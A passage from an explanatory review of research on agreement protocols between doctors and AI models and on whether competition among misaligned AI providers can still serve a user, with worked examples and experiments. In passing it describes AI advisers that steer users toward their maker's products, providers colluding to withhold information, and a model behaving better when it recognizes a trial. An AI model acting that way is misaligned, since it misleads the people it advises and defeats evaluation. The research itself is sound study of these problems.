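times, and chance leaves an error of about T^(1/3) at each value, which adds up to T^(2/3). *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) reuses the argument for smaller numbers of values.

### Naming an action, and adding more parties

Doctors may find it easier to name a treatment than to give a probability for every possible outcome. In another version of the protocol, each party proposes only the action it estimates to be best under the doctor's preferences, which must be available to the model. They agree when, by each party's own estimate, the other's proposal is at most ε worse than its own. Calibration now has to hold for each pair of proposals. For example, on the days when the doctor proposed surgery and the model then proposed medication, the model's forecasts of the outcomes must be right on average.

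The proof tracks the doctor's utility instead of squared error. Each disagreement raises utility by at least ε, not ε², so the limit is about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example above. This limit doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, whereas exchanging separate numbers for d quantities can take d/(ε²δ) rounds. But good calibration does take more days when there are more outcomes.

For n parties, Collina and colleagues require conversation calibration only between one central party and each of the others. Requiring every party to be calibrated given everyone else's predictions at once would create exponentially many conditions. Under the simpler requirement, agreement takes at most 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. The bound grows with n because the parties take turns, so no one has to speak more often in a larger group.

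Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy all of these conditions, whatever the other party does. If each day's case is an independent draw from the same prior, a limit that holds on 90% of days also holds with 90% probability for a single conversation. The paper therefore recovers Aaronson's theorem as a special case and extends it to actions and to predictions of several quantities.

### When agreement leaves information unused

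Suppose Alice sees one fair coin, Bob sees another, and they want to predict whether the coins match. Neither coin is informative by itself, so both say 50% and agree at once. Their predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they would know the answer if they showed each other the coins.

In *Collaborative Prediction* (SODA conference, 2026), Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked when a conversation can do as well as pooling the information. They compared the final predictions with those of the best predictor, chosen in hindsight, from a class that uses both parties' features. One such class is linear functions, which predict with a weighted sum of all the features. They wanted the average excess squared error to shrink to zero over time, even though neither party ever sees the other's features.

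This works under a weak-learning condition. Alice and Bob each have a class of predictors that use only their own features, and whenever some predictor in the joint class beats the best constant guess, some predictor in Alice's class or Bob's class must also beat it, if only slightly. Linear functions satisfy this condition because if a weighted sum of everyone's features is correlated with the outcome, Alice's part of the sum or Bob's part must be too. The coins violate it if the joint class includes the rule that checks whether they match, because that rule is always right and a predictor that sees only one coin can't beat 50%.

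Besides staying conversation-calibrated, Alice and Bob must each predict at least as well as every predictor in their own class on the days that share any given pair of latest predictions. Each party therefore has to keep using its own features throughout the conversation. A long enough conversation must include a round whose predictions neither Alice's class nor Bob's can improve by much.

Suppose a joint predictor could do much better than the predictions in that round. It would have to do better on the days with some specific prediction, say 60%. On those days, 60% is a constant guess, so by the weak-learning condition Alice or Bob would have a predictor that beats it. Neither does, so the joint predictor cannot be much better. Later rounds don't increase the error, so the final predictions are about as good as the benchmark.

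Collina and colleagues also proved that this argument needs the weak-learning condition. Whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which neither party can improve the predictions but a joint predictor can. The exchange is also necessary. In one of their examples, no formula that combines the parties' best separate predictions can match the best linear predictor on all the features.

The guarantee's value depends on the benchmark. In the coin example, the guarantee holds if the joint class contains only linear functions, but the best linear predictor also gives 50%. A richer class makes the guarantee more valuable but the weak-learning condition harder to satisfy.

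### Testing probabilities against actions

Shi and colleagues compared AI agents that exchange probabilities with agents that exchange only their preferred actions. They first used a "chained-parity" task that can be worked out by hand. Three fair coin flips, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equal +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct, rather than action 0, is

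0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the flips are +1, −1 and +1. The probability is then 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so action 0 is the better choice. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her and she announces 0.70. Bob infers that b₁ is +1, uses his own flip and announces 0.55. Alice infers from the drop that b₂ is −1, adds the last term and reaches 0.45, so they choose action 0.

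If they can name only actions, Alice proposes action 1. Bob's estimate is 0.55, so he proposes it too. He would have done the same with an estimate of 0.85 if b₂ had been +1, so Alice learns nothing from his reply, and they settle on action 1, which is the wrong action. They make this mistake whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens with probability 1/4. In those cases their action is correct 45% of the time instead of 55%, which lowers their overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The agreement theorem for actions still holds, since they agree in the second round.

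The researchers then used 6×6 mazes with a single correct route. Two agents each saw a different half of the cells and exchanged messages for four rounds before each move. Small transformers trained on the task solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but further rounds did not help when they exchanged actions. When the researchers made the probabilities overconfident and pulled them towards the other agent's last message, performance collapsed. They then trained a small network to correct each probability using the other agent's previous one, which restored nearly all of the lost performance.

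Pretrained language models needed the correction even without added distortion. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Asking for probabilities instead of exchanging actions helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly but not the other three. With a correction learned from 100 other mazes, every model's success rate in the fourth round at least doubled.

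However, part of this gain had little to do with communicating uncertainty. Every route ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right did about as well as the learned correction. GPT-5 did slightly better with the learned correction than with the rule, which is modest evidence that it could use the finer probabilities.

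More communication did not always help. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when each agent received the other's full response, although GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% when it could see the whole maze. Maze agents are a narrow test, but the results suggest that developers shouldn't assume a language model's stated probabilities are calibrated.

### Can people meet the conditions?

The main objection is that people may not be conversation-calibrated. A doctor who says 90% may be right only 70% of the time, or may give in to the model's number to end the conversation. Collina and colleagues reply that their condition is far weaker than Bayesian rationality and that simple algorithms can satisfy it. Doctors may still not meet it, and none of the three papers on agreement and collaboration includes an experiment with people.

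Half of the proof still holds when only the model is calibrated. The model's revised predictions are at least about as accurate as the doctor's previous ones. But the doctor's next reply can undo the gain, so there is no longer a limit on the length of the conversation or a guarantee that the final prediction is more accurate than the model's first.

A hospital could instead correct the doctor's predictions, as Shi and colleagues did with language models, but it would need a lot of data. Sorting the doctor's prediction and the model's previous one into ten levels each would give 100 combinations, so collecting 30 cases of each would take 3,000 patients for a single round. If the doctor changed habits in response to the corrections, some of those data would be out of date.

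In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues criticize agreement protocols for treating the person and the AI as equals, since the person is responsible for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI. Their method therefore assumes nothing about how the person behaves. The AI offers a list of possible answers, and the method limits how often the list omits a correct answer the person already had and how often it omits one the person missed. After each case, the method adjusts how inclusive the lists are. This keeps the average rate of each error below a limit the user sets, plus a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate.

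They tested this with 50 people, who each estimated the number of shapes in 20 briefly displayed images. In one version, participants who started with the correct answer in their range abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the AI's list left it out and 5.1% of the time when the list included it. The lists probably influenced them, because participants were randomly assigned to versions, and those whose AI had a looser limit on leaving out such answers abandoned correct answers more often. Images that mislead an AI may also be harder for people, which could explain part of the difference.

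This guarantee is easier to apply to people, but it is weaker. It covers the AI's lists but not the person's final decision, and an AI could satisfy it with a useless list of every possible answer. Agreement protocols guarantee a more accurate joint prediction, but only if both sides are calibrated and report in good faith. For now, they seem better suited to teams of AI agents, whose forecasts developers can record and correct, than to a doctor with a few hundred patients.

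## Can competing AI systems serve a user when none of them is aligned?

The agreement protocols assume that the doctor and the AI model share a goal. In the abstract of an MIT talk, *Learning and Incentives in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), Collina asked what happens if a pharmaceutical company built the model and "has a preference for the doctor prescribing their own drugs". She proposed letting the doctor consult models from several companies. She wrote that, under "a mild average alignment assumption", competition among the companies gets the doctor the same results as a perfectly aligned model would.

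She has described this work in similar terms elsewhere. Her abstract for NYU is about "partially misaligned AI advisors", and the accompanying biography says she works on "the foundations of responsible AI". Her profile in Gkatzelis and Hartline lists "trustworthy AI" as her first keyword and gives her aim as a theory of AI systems that "behave predictably and beneficially in multi-agent settings". She doesn't define "responsible" or "trustworthy" in either place.

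Collina spoke at two meetings of alignment researchers in 2025. In June, at the workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, she gave a 20-minute talk on how AI agents learn and strategize over time and joined a panel on coordination and cooperation. In the autumn, she presented the competition results at an invitation-only conference of the UK AI Security Institute in London. The institute wanted to get more theorists working on safety, including people new to the field, as Irving (2025) explained in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*. She does not seem to have published her views on how dangerous advanced AI could become or how governments should regulate it. Her co-authored papers mention regulation only briefly, as in the suggestion about auditing less profitable sellers.

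### The convex hull condition

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which ICML accepted in 2026, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a Stackelberg game with several leaders. Each AI provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its AI replies to anything the user might write. A trained model with fixed weights is such a rule. The user learns the rules, talks to the AIs and takes an action. Everyone's payoff depends only on that action and on the true state of the world, such as which drug would help a patient. Unlike the agreement protocols, the paper assumes a common prior.

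The convex hull condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities is close to the user's. For every action a and state y,

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

Here u is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, and all lie between 0 and 1. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the error.

In a made-up example on a larger scale, treatment A is better than treatment B by 1 for some patient. The maker of A profits from selling it, so it values the difference at +4, while the maker of B values it at −2. The equal-weight average is +1, the true difference. For a patient who does better on B by 1, the same commercial interests give +2 and −4, which average −1, again the true difference. The condition therefore holds exactly, even though each company always wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

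Now take 100 patients, of whom 60 do better on A and 40 on B. Both AIs can tell which patients are which, but the doctor can't. The table shows total payoffs compared with giving everyone B:

| | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information: everyone gets A | 20 | 320 | −280 | 20 |
| Full information: 60 get A, 40 get B | 60 | 240 | −120 | 60 |

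If neither AI is informative, the doctor gives everyone A. The maker of B would then gain 160 by having its AI reveal which patients need which drug, so this is not an equilibrium. The maker of B could gain even more by wrongly recommending B for some of the patients who need A, but then the maker of A would gain by revealing the truth.

The general proof works the same way. If an outcome is worse for the user than full information, revealing everything would raise the user's payoff and the weighted average of the providers' payoffs by the same amount. At least one provider would then gain by revealing everything, so the outcome cannot be an equilibrium. If the average matches the user's utility only to within ε, it can be off by ε at each of the two outcomes, so the user can lose up to 2ε. Only the proof uses the average, so the user never has to compute it or know the weights.

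Advisers with opposing interests may not help a user if they ignore each other. In an example by Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge hears from a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. If each acts as though the judge heard no one else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which is the most the lawyer can include while the judge still acquits everyone in the group. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, the same as if the judge convicted everyone. If the lawyers respond to each other, the judge is always right in equilibrium.

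Providers could still coordinate by paying each other to withhold information. Suppose the maker of A had three times as much at stake. Full information would cost it 240 and earn the maker of B only 160, so it could pay the maker of B 200 to stay silent, and both would profit. The convex hull condition would still hold with different weights. Collina and colleagues do not consider such payments, or mergers, which would have the same effect. Providers could not keep the user uninformed by threatening to change their advice later, as the pricing agents do with their prices, because any provider in this setting can always reveal everything itself.

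### What the user has to be able to do

The proof works only if the outcome is the same whichever provider reveals the information. Collina and colleagues show that this holds whenever a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action given everything the user and the AIs know. An aligned AI could do this, for example, if its messages were long enough to contain all of its information. When the condition holds, a user who consults every AI and reasons perfectly gets within 2ε of the best possible payoff in every equilibrium.

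Even an aligned AI could often give the user only a good estimate of what each action is worth. A small difference between two estimates could make a rational user switch actions, and a provider might care a lot about the switch. The second theorem avoids this problem by assuming a user who responds noisily. She states her honest estimates in every round and then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated value), so small differences change her behavior only slightly. A higher λ means fewer mistakes. With five actions and λ = 50, the noise lowers her expected payoff by at most about 0.03.

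This theorem also requires the user's and the AIs' information to be substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Alice's and Bob's coins violate this, because each coin is useless without the other. The guarantee is also weak for conversations of realistic length. Even with two actions and ε = 0, it guarantees the user a payoff within 0.1 of the best possible only after about 10²⁸ rounds. Users may do far better in real conversations than the theorem guarantees.

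The third theorem is about a user who tries every AI and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, as a hospital might before signing a contract. It needs no further assumptions about who knows what. Any provider that offered what a perfectly aligned AI would offer would win the user, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider did so. In every equilibrium, she therefore gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI could give her. This may be less than the best possible payoff if, for example, conversations are too short.

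All three theorems assume that the user can judge the advice. Even the noisy user has correct beliefs and makes mistakes only when choosing an action. The user who picks one AI has to know how good its advice is on average, which is hard if treatments take years to show results, or if a model can recognize a trial and behaves better during it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming optimal use and correct beliefs, and they call for protocols that don't rely on "computationally implausible behavior". They also note that AI agents with long memories may not fit a model in which providers commit to fixed rules.

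Competition can do harm when users judge badly. El (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that language models became less aligned when market pressure rewarded them for winning audiences. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because an audience may reward a message that is convincing but false. Providers in the third theorem also care only about what the user does, not whether she is their customer. Real AI companies want customers, so El's setting seems closer to the current market in this respect.

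### Is the condition realistic?

The convex hull condition can fail when all providers share a bias. The makers of drugs A and B both profit when a patient takes a drug. Suppose taking A would leave a patient worse off by 1 than taking nothing. The maker of A values giving A at +2 and the maker of B values it at −1, so the average is +0.5, which favours giving the drug. An insurer's AI with an equally strong interest in prescribing nothing would offset the shared bias.

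Collina and colleagues reply that the condition becomes easier to satisfy as more varied AIs become available. They also prove that it probably holds if developers all aim at the user's utility and their errors are independent and average out to zero. With 5 actions and 20 possible states, their formula requires 415 AIs for a 95% chance of an error below 0.1. There are far fewer major AI companies than 415. Models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, and the paper offers no remedy for a bias that every AI shares.

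The researchers tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini played the user and scored 1,000 scenarios as an "everyday person". GPT-4.1 then rephrased this prompt to create 100 imperfect AIs, whose scores also came from GPT-4.1-mini. For MovieLens, the user's utility was the average human rating of each film, and the AIs were again 100 versions of one prompt. The researchers fitted the best weighted combination of the AIs' scores on part of the data and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single AI's on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 made little difference.

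Results were similar when the AIs started from six different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS, or fans of different genres for MovieLens. The third dataset, OpinionQA, shows how people and nine language models answered Pew survey questions. On each of four surveys, the researchers tried to match the answers of 50 randomly chosen people, and weighted combinations of models again did better than any single model.

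The plain average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI on MovieLens. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled out, so the AIs probably shared some of their errors. This may be partly because they all rated films too high or too low by a similar amount, which the condition allows. The experiments also measured average error, while the theorems need a limit on the largest error. The experiments therefore support the idea that a mix of AIs can be closer to a user than any one of them, but they don't show that ε is small in practice.

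A second set of experiments simulated the game in which the user picks one AI. It used three small payoff tables, each with five or six AIs. Two tables were invented, and the third was based on MovieLens ratings by fans of six genres. The user's payoff never fell below the 2ε bound, as the theorem guarantees. She usually did better than the bound, and in most cases adding a second AI brought a significant gain. This gain is the paper's best answer to the worry that AI markets have few providers. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition doesn't always help when the condition fails.

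With only one provider, the condition requires that provider to be nearly aligned. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) drops the condition and studies how accurate a user can be with a single misaligned adviser. It also calls broad claims about equilibria with several advisers "delicate".

### Many users with different values

The first paper models a single user, who can represent many people only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models many users with different values, and providers who care about what all of those users do. It won the ICLR workshop award and is dedicated to the memory of Emily Ryu, a co-author of the first paper.

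The result depends on whether providers can treat users differently. A chatbot with accounts and memory can follow a different conversation rule for each person, while a model that anyone can download follows the same rule for everyone. With personalization, the earlier proof applies to each user separately, because a provider can inform one user without changing what the others learn.

This requires "weak market alignment", an extension of the convex hull condition. Each provider's utility must be approximately a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Every user then does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what every provider knows. Some providers can violate the condition as long as a group of the others satisfies it. The aligned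 AI used for comparison then knows everything that all members of this group know.

Without personalization, users can remain uninformed even when the same condition holds. In a version of the paper's counterexample, two users each get 1 for the right action, 0.01 for doing nothing and 0 for a wrong action, and there are too many possible actions for guessing to be worthwhile. The first provider gets 1/4 if user 1 acts correctly and 3/4 if user 2 does nothing. The second provider gets the same payoffs with the users swapped. If both providers reveal nothing, both users do nothing, and each provider gets 3/4. If either provider revealed the right action, both users would take it, and each provider would get only 1/4. So both providers stay silent, and each user gets 0.01 instead of 1. With personalization, each provider would reveal the right action to the user whose correct action benefits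 it.

Collina and colleagues prove a guarantee for anonymous models under "strong market alignment", which requires a provider's utility to be close to a nonnegatively weighted combination of the users' utilities. If providers can reveal everything they know, each user loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any of these providers gives her. If they can't, users can identify themselves in the first message, which leaves one fewer round for the rest of the conversation. However, a provider that satisfies strong market alignment exactly never benefits from making all users worse off, so the condition removes much of the original conflict of interest. The guarantee is also fragile, because a single new user whom a provider wants to keep uninformed can make an existing user worse off. With personalization, new users don't affect existing users' guarantees.

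The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Adding models improved the fit for weak market alignment, but some groups were consistently harder to match, including, among political groups, people who described themselves as very conservative. The error for strong market alignment was about 30–40% larger. With one model, 1/λ for the worst-covered political group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model, and adding one or two more models reduced it by orders of magnitude. Even when 1/λ is 7, an error of 0.05 could mean a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

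The researchers point out that these models were not competing for the groups, and that a small average error doesn't rule out large errors on some questions. The data therefore test whether providers' preferences are varied enough, but not whether real providers would respond to competition as the theorems assume.
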